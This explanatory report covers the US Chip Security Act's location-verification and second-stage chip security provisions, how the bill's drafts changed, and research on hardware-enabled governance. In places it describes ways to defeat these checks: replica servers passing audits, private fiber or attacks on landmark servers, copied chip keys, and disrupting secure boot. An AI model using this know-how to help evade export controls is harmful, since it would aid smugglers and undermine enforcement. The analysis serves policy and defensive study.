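# Secondary chip security mechanisms in the US Chip Security Act

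## What does the Chip Security Act require, and what is its second stage?

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that aims to stop the smuggling of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. It has two stages. The first would bar exports of these chips unless they carry some means of checking their location. The second would have the Commerce Department study what further safeguards the chips should carry and require any it finds appropriate. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill on May 8, 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the House version a week later. Lawmakers have since rewritten the second stage, and in November 2026 they were still considering the bill for inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, according to Newsroom America's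 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### The smuggling problem

The chips at issue are the data center processors used to train and run large AI models. Since 2022 the US government has restricted their export to China, and sellers need a license from the Commerce Department to ship them there. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls.

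Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. An earlier estimate put the figure for 2024 at about 100,000, but *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that it could be anything from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions. These estimates are uncertain because they start from the schemes that investigators and journalists have uncovered, and the share that goes undetected is a guess.

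In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment over one of those schemes, charging three men with ties to Super Micro Computer, a California maker of AI servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as their final user, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, the same weeks in which Cotton and the House sponsors introduced their bill.

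To satisfy auditors, the men allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Ting-Wei Sun, the broker in the scheme, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then put them on the replicas. The replicas were first used for the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025, and some were reused for a Commerce Department inspection. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The company is not a defendant.

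Besides inspections, BIS draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips and companies' own disclosures, and these sources do catch smugglers. But a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is a chance for diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS had "no reliable way" of knowing where chips end up after the first export. Limited funding is part of the problem. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an agency with a small budget and outdated technology, and doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would close the gap.

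### The first stage: where is the chip?

The bill covers products that BIS classifies under export codes 3A090 and 3A001.z (chips), 4A090 and 4A003.z (computers and other products), or any successor codes. These are data-center processors such as Nvidia's H100 and the servers that hold them, not the standard graphics cards in gaming PCs. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that explicitly excludes consumer hardware. The May 2025 text has no such clause and relies only on the codes.

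The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered product. The rule would apply before anyone exports the product, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not cover a chip that is already in a data center abroad and never changes hands. Within the same 180 days, license holders would have to start telling BIS promptly if they obtain credible information that a product is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user, or has been tampered with. The Secretary could also keep a record of every covered product's location and current user.

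The Act requires a technique that is "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, but does not specify which one. The leading candidate is ping-based location verification, which estimates a chip's distance from the time a message takes to travel. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key built into its hardware, which identifies the chip. The server times the exchange. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. If the server were in Singapore, that would rule out all of mainland China.

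Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the chip will usually be a good deal closer than the limit. It is hard for a smuggler to make a chip look closer than it is, because delaying a reply makes it look farther away and no signal in fiber can travel faster than light. GPS lacks this protection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that an attacker can fake a GPS position with about $200 of equipment. Timing replies is more secure than GPS but less precise, with a precision somewhere between 10 and 1,000 kilometers. That is often enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building.

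Avellar and Grunewald mention two ways to evade the method. Private fiber lines carry replies faster than the ordinary internet traffic the system is tuned to, and attackers could target the landmark servers themselves. They also note that a chip can answer only once someone has installed and connected it, so the method doesn't work while chips are in a crate or a warehouse. Still, a dummy server with a genuine sticker cannot sign a reply, and the auditors in the Super Micro case had no such check.

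The method is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the method with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Tavenner reports that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them.

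### The second stage: section 4(b)

Knowing a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. In the CSIS analysis, critics of location checks point out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a contractor for the Chinese military. Location verification also does not by itself stop a smuggled chip from working. The bill takes up these issues in its second stage, which it labels "secondary requirements". *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, describes this stage as "second-level security mechanisms".

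It begins with an assessment. Within one year of enactment, the Secretary must identify "what additional mechanisms, if any," to add to location verification. The bill's definition of a mechanism is loose enough to take in almost anything: software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The additions may serve four purposes:

- better compliance with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the controls;
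- preventing, hindering and detecting unauthorized use, access or exploitation of the chips;
- identifying and monitoring the middlemen who smuggle them;
- achieving any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary considers appropriate.

The fourth purpose is much broader than the others. Read literally, it would let a Secretary propose a safeguard for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

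The U.S. Senate text requires the assessment to examine three kinds of method. The first is protection against tampering with a chip or disabling it. The second is workload verification, which means checking what kind or amount of computation a chip has performed. The third is a way to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The bill does not define that phrase, which could cover anything from slowing a chip to shutting it off. The CSIS analysis mentions a prohibition on disabling chips without due process, but the May 2025 text contains no such prohibition. A catch-all clause adds any other method the Secretary thinks suitable for preventing unauthorized use.

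For each method, the Secretary must examine whether it is feasible, reliable and effective, and weigh its drawbacks against its benefits. The drawbacks include any loss of chip performance and any new vulnerability the safeguard might introduce, since a feature that lets an outsider inspect or restrict a chip may also give an attacker a way in. The benefits are better compliance and a better chance of detecting or preventing misuse. The study must also cover how easily someone could tamper with each method or disable it.

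The Secretary must also estimate what it would cost to defeat the safeguards "at-scale", which may be the most useful item on the list. Breaking one chip in a laboratory with expensive tools is of little use to a smuggler, who needs a method that works on thousands. AI Frontiers recounts a Bloomberg report of more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, that went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is roughly $37,000 a chip. A workaround that costs a few hundred dollars per chip would have little effect on such a trade, but one that costs tens of thousands could end it. The bill sets no threshold and leaves the Secretary to decide how much protection is enough.

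Commerce must report the results to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee by the same one-year deadline. The report must name any mechanisms that Commerce intends to require and give a roadmap for introducing them. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

If the Secretary determines that any mechanisms are appropriate, the Secretary must require them on covered products within two years of completing the assessment. Exporters could therefore face new hardware requirements up to three years after enactment. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025) attributes the slower pace to the years chipmakers need to develop a new generation of chips. CSIS estimates that major design and manufacturing changes take two to three years from concept through validation,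 so the schedule allows roughly one design cycle. The Secretary must "prioritize confidentiality" in carrying out the requirements, but the bill does not explain what this involves.

So Commerce must carry out the study but does not have to require any of the safeguards. It would comply fully with section 4(b) if it examined everything on the list, concluded that nothing was worth adding and reported that to Congress. Once it finds a mechanism appropriate, however, it no longer has discretion, because the bill uses "shall" for what follows.

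Two years after enactment, and annually for the next three years, Commerce would have to assess mechanisms developed in the preceding year and tell Congress whether any should be added to the existing secondary requirements or replace them. The first review could be due a year before those requirements take effect. The provision does not separately require Commerce to impose any mechanism it recommends.

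The Senate bill has Commerce carry out the assessment, the report and the annual reviews in coordination with the Secretary of Defense, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* leaves all three to Commerce alone. Under both bills, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether a mechanism is appropriate.

### What exporters would get in return

The sponsors present the bill as a way to increase chip sales as well as reduce diversion. Its opening principles suggest that security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to more partner countries. The reasoning is that regulators have to restrict whole countries when they cannot see where chips go, and might be less strict if they could check afterwards. IAPS makes the same argument for location verification, and Cotton and Huizenga repeated it in a letter to the Commerce Secretary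 the day after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. In *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), they wrote that anti-diversion methods would let American companies "open new markets", and asked the department to begin requiring such methods without waiting for Congress.

Under the operative text, the annual reports to congressional committees must include any recommendations for relaxing the rules on which countries may receive chips, but changing the controls would take a separate decision. The recommendations concern only chips that meet the requirements developed under section 4(b), the second stage, so location verification alone would not qualify a chip. If Commerce found no secondary mechanism appropriate, there would be no such requirements to meet. Exporters would then bear the cost of the first stage, and the bill would give them no route to lighter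 controls.

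## How has the second stage changed since May 2025?

Lawmakers have rewritten the Chip Security Act at least four times since they introduced it, and the second stage has become weaker. The bill now names fewer methods for Commerce to study and would give it two years instead of one to do so. Commerce would also no longer have to require the safeguards it finds appropriate.

The earliest rewrite, from July 15, 2025, is a line-by-line edit of the wording shared by the House and U.S. Senate bills, and it changes "secondary requirements" to "enhancements". Six weeks later, Huizenga (2025) turned it into *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, a draft amendment to that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The draft was unfinished, with "??" in place of one deadline and a bracketed question about what record Commerce is supposed to keep. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved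 another version in March 2026, and Rehman (2026) quotes its main deadlines and powers in a critical blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) submitted a new text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the next NDAA.

| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 NDAA amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the safeguards | Secondary mechanisms | Enhancements | Enhanced mechanisms | Enhancements, or enhanced mechanisms |
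| Methods to study | Tamper prevention; workload verification; modifying the functionality of illicitly acquired chips; any other suitable method | Tamper prevention; any other suitable method | Rehman does not quote this part | Tamper prevention; any other suitable method |
| Deadline for the study | One year after enactment | Two years, though the report on it is due after one | Two years | Two years, then annually for three years |
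| If Commerce finds a safeguard appropriate | It "shall" require it within two years | It "shall" require it within two years | It "may" require it within two years | It "may" require it within two years |
| Limits | Commerce must "prioritize confidentiality" | Rules of construction; a waiver linked to foreign competition | Rehman does not quote this part | Rules of construction; a revised waiver |

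### What Commerce would study

The list of methods in the July 2025 draft no longer includes workload verification or changes to the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. It still includes tamper prevention and the catch-all clause.

The July draft also narrows the purpose of the safeguards. In the May bill, they were meant to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use, access or exploitation of chips, while in the July draft they are meant only to detect diversion. If a Chinese military contractor remotely rents computing time on chips that a foreign data center bought legally, a check for diversion may find nothing wrong because the chips have not moved. Workload verification could in principle have caught some such cases.

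The June 2026 text still mentions access in one place. An initial study, separate from the one on enhancements, must identify ways to verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed". But the requirement that follows from that study covers only diversion to "destinations of concern", meaning countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the Secretary names.

The broadest purpose in the May bill was any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considers appropriate. It lasted through August 2025 but was gone by June 2026, replaced by three purposes that favor industry: ensuring US technology leadership, implementing the mechanisms in an orderly way, and addressing industry feedback about them. Commerce would still have to estimate the cost of defeating the safeguards at scale.

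The July draft also changed what Commerce does with a promising safeguard. Under the May bill, Commerce would develop requirements for outfitting chips with the safeguard. From July on, it would instead develop incentives for the industry to adopt it. Both 2025 drafts suggest faster export licensing for chips that carry the safeguard, which could be a valuable reward if licenses are slow. The June 2026 text keeps the incentives but no longer mentions faster licensing, so it is unclear what the incentives would be. It also adds support for research, for example on threat models and on tracing materials through a chip's life.

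### Enhancements to what?

An enhancement improves the mechanisms already in place under the first stage, which have also changed. The 2025 drafts still require a mechanism that allows location verification, but they add audits and company certifications to the examples of mechanisms. The March 2026 text no longer requires location verification specifically. It calls for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted and lets Commerce choose the method.

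The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, read the March text the same way. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes mechanisms "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". A legal attestation here is a company's written statement that its chips are accounted for, rather than a signed message from the chip.

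As a result, the second stage might not involve any changes to chips. If Commerce chose audits for the first stage, an enhancement could simply be a better audit, since both 2026 texts let Commerce require additional mechanisms to be "otherwise implemented" instead of built into the product. Rehman notes that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. A data center that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, as the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly did with their replica servers, so requiring unannounced audits would be an obvious enhancement.

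The June text also lets Commerce set different first-stage mechanisms for different regions and companies. For instance, Commerce could accept attestations from a large American cloud provider and demand location checks from a little-known reseller. This seems sensible, but it means there may be no single set of mechanisms for the second stage to improve.

### From "shall" to "may"

All the 2025 versions require Commerce to act on its own findings. The May bill and the July draft require it to impose any mechanism the Secretary determines to be appropriate. Huizenga's August draft is a little stricter, because the duty applies as soon as the study identifies an enhancement, even if no one has separately determined that it is appropriate.

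The most important edit to the second stage is the change from "shall" to "may", which was made by March 2026 and kept in the June text. Under either 2026 text, Commerce could spend two years on the study, report to Congress that tamper-resistant chips are feasible, cheap and appropriate, and still not require them. Rehman estimates that the improved mechanisms would become mandatory in about four years at worst, but this assumes that Commerce decides to require them, which it may never do.

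The change also makes the two-year limit rather odd. In the 2025 versions, it is a deadline for carrying out a duty. With "may", it reads more like an expiry date on a power, so Commerce could not use this provision for an enhancement more than two years after the study. Commerce might still be able to act after that, because the June text leaves its other enforcement powers under export control law intact.

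The first stage has also loosened. The March text requires a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment makes this duty optional by changing the wording to "may include". Without these reports, Commerce would know less about how the basic mechanisms were failing when it studied how to improve them.

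### Do the rules of construction ban kill switches?

Drafts since July 2025 contain "rules of construction", which guide how courts and agencies read a statute. The best-known rule concerns kill switches, which shut a chip off remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. Under the June 2026 wording, nothing in the provision may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" require either one, or any other mechanism that may hinder what a chip can do. The same rule covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The word "meaningfully" is new in the June wording and presumably allows for small added risks.

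Under this rule, the Act does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but the rule does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one. The July, August and June texts also do not contain the prohibition on disabling chips without due process that CSIS describes.

The rule had more effect in 2025, when Commerce would otherwise have had to require kill switches if they were found appropriate. The second stage now uses "may", so it would not oblige Commerce to require anything even without the rule. The rule still limits what Commerce must do in the first stage, where "shall" remains. In the second stage, it mostly signals what Congress has in mind.

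A separate rule covers location checks. The 2025 drafts do not direct Commerce to mandate "hardware-based" location verification. The June text refers instead to location verification that requires physical changes to hardware. This wording is clearer because a ping-based check relies on a key already built into the chip and needs only new firmware or software. The rule does not cover tamper prevention, so Commerce could still ask for a tamper-resistant enclosure or a redesigned security module.

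The other rules limit who and what the Act covers. Commerce does not have to apply the mechanism requirements to companies that only manufacture chips to someone else's design, or to products not meant for AI data centers. Under the June text, Commerce could still require those manufacturers to supply information for its record of exported chips. The June text also excludes chips inside the United States.

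### What the catch-all could bring back

The catch-all lets Commerce study any method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. This broad phrase comes from the May bill, and the July draft removed it from the list of purposes but kept it in the catch-all. Both deleted methods fall under the catch-all.

Workload verification has the better chance of returning. It observes a chip without restricting it, so the rule about hindering functionality would not apply unless the checks slowed the chip down. Commerce could argue that knowing what a chip is computing helps enforce export rules, and better compliance with export control law is still a listed purpose.

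Remote disabling would be harder to justify. On a literal reading, Commerce could study it and could also require it, since no rule forbids this. But an enhancement has to improve the first-stage mechanisms, which are meant to detect diversion, and a kill switch does not help detect it. A chipmaker that sued could also point out that Congress considered this method, deleted it and named kill switches as something the Act does not call for. Judges differ on how much weight to give deleted language, but a cautious agency would probably not want to test the question in court.

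### An early study and a harder waiver

The June 2026 text adds a study before the first stage. Commerce would have to start the study on the day of enactment, consult chip companies, security experts and researchers, and report to Congress within 210 days. The report would have to recommend first-stage mechanisms that are effective, technically feasible and cost-effective. The first-stage requirement would apply only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations, so cautious recommendations could weaken the requirement before it takes effect.

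The May bill provided for recommendations on lighter export controls only for chips that met the second-stage requirements. The June text fixes this flaw by requiring the study's 210-day report to include any such recommendations for chips with first-stage mechanisms. Exporters hoping for lighter controls would no longer depend on Commerce finding an enhancement worth requiring.

The June text also contains a waiver, revised from the one in the July and August 2025 drafts. Those drafts let Commerce waive any of the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice, but only if it had first issued a Foreign Direct Product Rule and that rule had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. A Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

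Under the June version the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and determine that:

- chip security mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness;
- they are inconsistent with US national security interests;
- Commerce's powers under export control law have not dealt with the problem of foreign chips that escape the Act's requirements.

All three conditions must hold, and Congress must receive 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. On paper, this waiver is harder to use than the previous one. It matters more for the first stage than for the second, because the bill says only that Commerce "may" require second-stage enhancements, so Commerce can decline to impose them without a waiver.

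Neither Rehman nor CBO mentions a 210-day study or a waiver in the March 2026 text. CBO describes a report to Congress on how well the mechanisms work but gives no date for it.

### A worked timetable

If the Act became law on January 1, 2027, the latest dates would be as follows.

| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Report on first-stage mechanisms | No such report | July 30, 2027 |
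| Proposed first-stage rule | No separate deadline | September 28, 2027 |
| First-stage requirement | June 30, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Study of second-stage safeguards | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Second-stage requirement | January 1, 2030, if Commerce finds a mechanism appropriate | January 1, 2031, if Commerce chooses to impose one |

So the longest wait for second-stage safeguards grows from three years to four. These are ceilings, and Commerce could move faster.

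The June text requires the study to be repeated annually for three years, with the last one due by January 1, 2032. If each study opens a new two-year window, Commerce could impose an enhancement as late as January 1, 2034. The May bill also had annual reviews, but they led only to recommendations. Under the June text, a safeguard that was not ready in 2029 would be reconsidered, but a Secretary who would prefer not to decide could wait for the next study.

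The August 2025 draft set the deadline for reporting the study's results before the deadline for the study itself. With the same enactment date, the report would be due by January 2028 and the study by January 2029. The drafters seem to have extended the study's deadline and forgotten to extend the report's. The June text allows two years for both.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, presented the bill as a way to keep exported chips from the Chinese military.

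CBO estimated in May that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the committee's version, costing $12 million through 2031. That is a small team for a rule that covers every exported data center chip. The $12 million covers only the employees' pay, not what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms.

The bill's path to becoming law is now the NDAA. Huizenga's amendment is dated June 28, 2026, but the text is only a submission and does not show that the House adopted it. In mid-July, Beijing denounced a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the NDAA (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense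 Authorization*).

On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the NDAA. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and Bloomberg reported that the final text was expected within days. The article describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". That fits the looser first stage of the 2026 drafts, but it does not show whether the second stage survived the negotiations, or in what form.

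Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who sponsors one of the other two bills, has said the export control measures are "baked into" the defense bill. But the Senate had not passed the bill as of December 7, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to pass it without delay.

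## How would the proposed safeguards work, and how ready are they?

The three methods in the May 2025 bill come from research on hardware-enabled governance, which means using features in or around AI chips to monitor how the chips are used or enforce rules on their use. Most of this research dates from 2024 or later. Current chips contain some of the necessary parts, such as built-in cryptographic keys and counters that track how much work a chip does. Researchers have not yet shown that these parts would withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip.

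### Where the ideas come from

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out much of the agenda and covers all three of the bill's methods. CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every data center AI chip. The module would block the chip from running unless the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating license. Users could also prove facts about a computation to an outsider, such as how much computing it took. CNAS considered protection against tampering the main technical challenge.

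RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, focuses more narrowly on technical solutions that would exempt products from export codes 3A090 and 4A090, two of the codes the bill uses. It proposes licenses that expire and limits on which chips can work together. Both fall under what the bill calls modifying functionality.

The third proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), began as a concept by David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The original *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets two main requirements: nobody should be able to bypass the checks without permanently breaking the chip, and officials should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. An interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), followed that August. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled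 Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the full design, in which a small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that goes in or out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both the processor and the chip. FlexHEG therefore combines all three of the bill's methods.

These proposals have different aims. CNAS saw export enforcement as the near-term use and international agreements as a later one, and its follow-up paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), starts from the problems of export control. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie expect FlexHEG's most distinctive advantages to be in international governance. For example, it could help the United States and China check that neither is training a model above an agreed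 size. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, also treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify.

How much security a chip needs depends on whether the goal is to verify a treaty or enforce export controls. Under a treaty, inspectors might visit data centers, and a government that feared being caught would hesitate to break a seal. A smuggler whose chips are already in China expects no inspector, so a seal would not deter them. Export enforcement requires simpler checks than a treaty would, but it can rely less on someone finding evidence of tampering later.

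### Tamper prevention

Nearly every proposal relies on a private key inside the chip, like the one that signs replies in a location check. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature is genuine. Nvidia fuses such keys into its H100 chips during manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms.

If an owner can copy the private key to another device, that device can impersonate the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that this would defeat ping-based location verification, because the other device could answer from the approved data center while the real chip ran somewhere else. The other device could also sign false records of what the chip had computed. Only the stickers on the replica servers in the Super Micro case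 were genuine, but with copied keys the servers could have passed a location check too.

A smuggler can use a copied key to impersonate only one chip, so a smuggler with 8,000 chips would need 8,000 keys. The bill's "at-scale" test concerns the cost of obtaining each key, but the first successful attack could reveal a cheap way to repeat it.

The chip must also run the right firmware. The manufacturer signs each version, and a feature called secure boot checks the signature before the chip runs it. Rollback protection rejects older versions, which may have known flaws. Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that someone with physical access can sometimes disrupt the signature check electrically, so that unauthorized firmware passes. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check.

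An enclosure protects the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which let an inspector quickly see that someone has interfered, from those that respond to an intrusion. A responsive enclosure could use sensors to monitor a fine conductive mesh in its walls. If someone cut the mesh, the system would wipe the chip's keys or blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. Researchers have also considered coating the chip with a thin layer of reactive particles that would burn it out.

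Another design, which needs no battery, derives a secret key from small manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless active sensors are also running.

Secure enclosures have protected cryptographic devices for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 security standard. But an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians also need to replace failed parts. Even rare false alarms would be a nuisance. If each enclosure gave one per century, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about two a week.

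The H100's existing protections were meant for cloud customers who share a machine. According to Ansari, RAND found that they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect. To deter companies and smugglers, it only has to make cheating cost more than compliance. Even a government with a specialized laboratory would find it uneconomical to alter thousands of chips one at a time, though it might try to insert a flaw at the factory.

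### Workload verification

The simplest kind of workload verification uses a chip's performance counters, which on the H100 track arithmetic operations, memory use, power and the data moving between chips. The chip would sign the counts with its private key, and a verifier would check the signature. The weak point is the counters themselves, which engineers designed for debugging software. Ansari considers them the least secure option against a determined adversary because firmware can access them.

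Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, but it averages 40% of that because it spends time waiting for data. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. These chips would take about 290 days to reach that threshold.

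Each chip's record shows about 3 × 10^21 operations, and would show the same number if the chip had spent the 90 days on a thousand small, unrelated jobs. To learn the size of the training run, a verifier needs to know which chips worked together and to have all their records. If the company left out 700 of those records, the run would appear to have used less than 10^24 operations. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs.

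FlexHEG would count the operations used to train a model through a chain of signed receipts. When one chip passes a partial result to another, its guarantee processor attaches a receipt for the operations that produced that result. The next chip's guarantee processor adds its own count, and so on until the model is finished. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge some open problems, such as developers hiding computation in what they claim is training data.

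To show that no other large run took place, the company would have to account for all its chip time, which in the example is 2.16 million chip-hours, including any hours when chips were idle or switched off. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

These safeguards reduce confidentiality because a full set of records reveals how many chips a developer used, when, and for how long, which competitors would like to know. FlexHEG could reduce the disclosure by combining receipts on the devices and releasing only a statement such as "fewer than 10^25 operations".

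A developer could also misdescribe the work even if the count is accurate. One way to check is for the developer to save snapshots of the model during training, and for the verifier to re-run the computation between two of them and see whether the result matches. Re-running 1% of the example would take 100 similar chips about nine days. That is feasible, but the verifier needs the developer's code, data and partly trained model. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the check in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they admit is "a tall order".

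A trusted execution environment might remove the need for one. It is an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read, and it can sign a statement about which program ran there. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that Nvidia's version did not yet support jobs spread over several AI chips, although Nvidia had suggested its next generation would.

Verifiers could also infer the type of work from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested them against users who disguise their workloads.

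A more basic limit for export enforcement is that a chip's activity may not reveal who is using it or why. Petrie and colleagues note that searching software for security flaws looks the same at the chip level whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them. Likewise, a usage record could show that someone trained a large model in a Malaysian data center without showing that the customer was a Chinese military contractor. The record would be more useful for contradicting a declared use, such as a company's claim that it needed the chips for video streaming.

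### Functionality modification

Expiring licenses are the most developed idea for changing what an illicitly acquired chip can do. A license of this kind is a small digital file, unrelated to an export license, that allows a chip to do a set amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues describe how it would operate:

- The issuer, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, signs the file with its own private key, and the chip checks the signature.
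- The file names one chip, so it does not work on any other.
- Each file has a higher number than the last, so an owner cannot use an old one again.
- A meter tracks the chip's work, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out.

The issuer holds the key that signs licenses, so a smuggler could not forge one by copying a chip's key. To get around the licenses, the smuggler would have to tamper with the meter or the part that slows the chip, so licenses depend on tamper prevention too.

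In the training example, each chip performs about 10^21 operations a month. A license for that many operations would need monthly renewal, so the issuer could cut off a diverted chip within a month. Intel already sells a similar kind of license through its On Demand program, which unlocks certain processor features when a customer buys one.

Under RAND's version, a chip whose license expires falls to 1% of its normal performance. A lawful user's chips would also slow down if a renewal failed because of an outage at the issuer or a mistake in its records. A job with one day left would then take 100 days. Chips in a large training run often have to wait for one another, so a single expired license could slow the whole cluster. Longer licenses would make this less common, but they would also give smugglers more time before their chips slow down.

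With FlexHEG, a chip whose license has expired could switch to a restrictive set of basic rules, such as a cap on cluster size, instead of shutting down. But Petrie and colleagues also suggest requiring firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and blocking chips that miss one, which would lock out lawful users who fell behind.

The part of the chip that enforces a license could be small. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads thousands of off-switches across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small off-switches leave enough room for defenses against physical attack.

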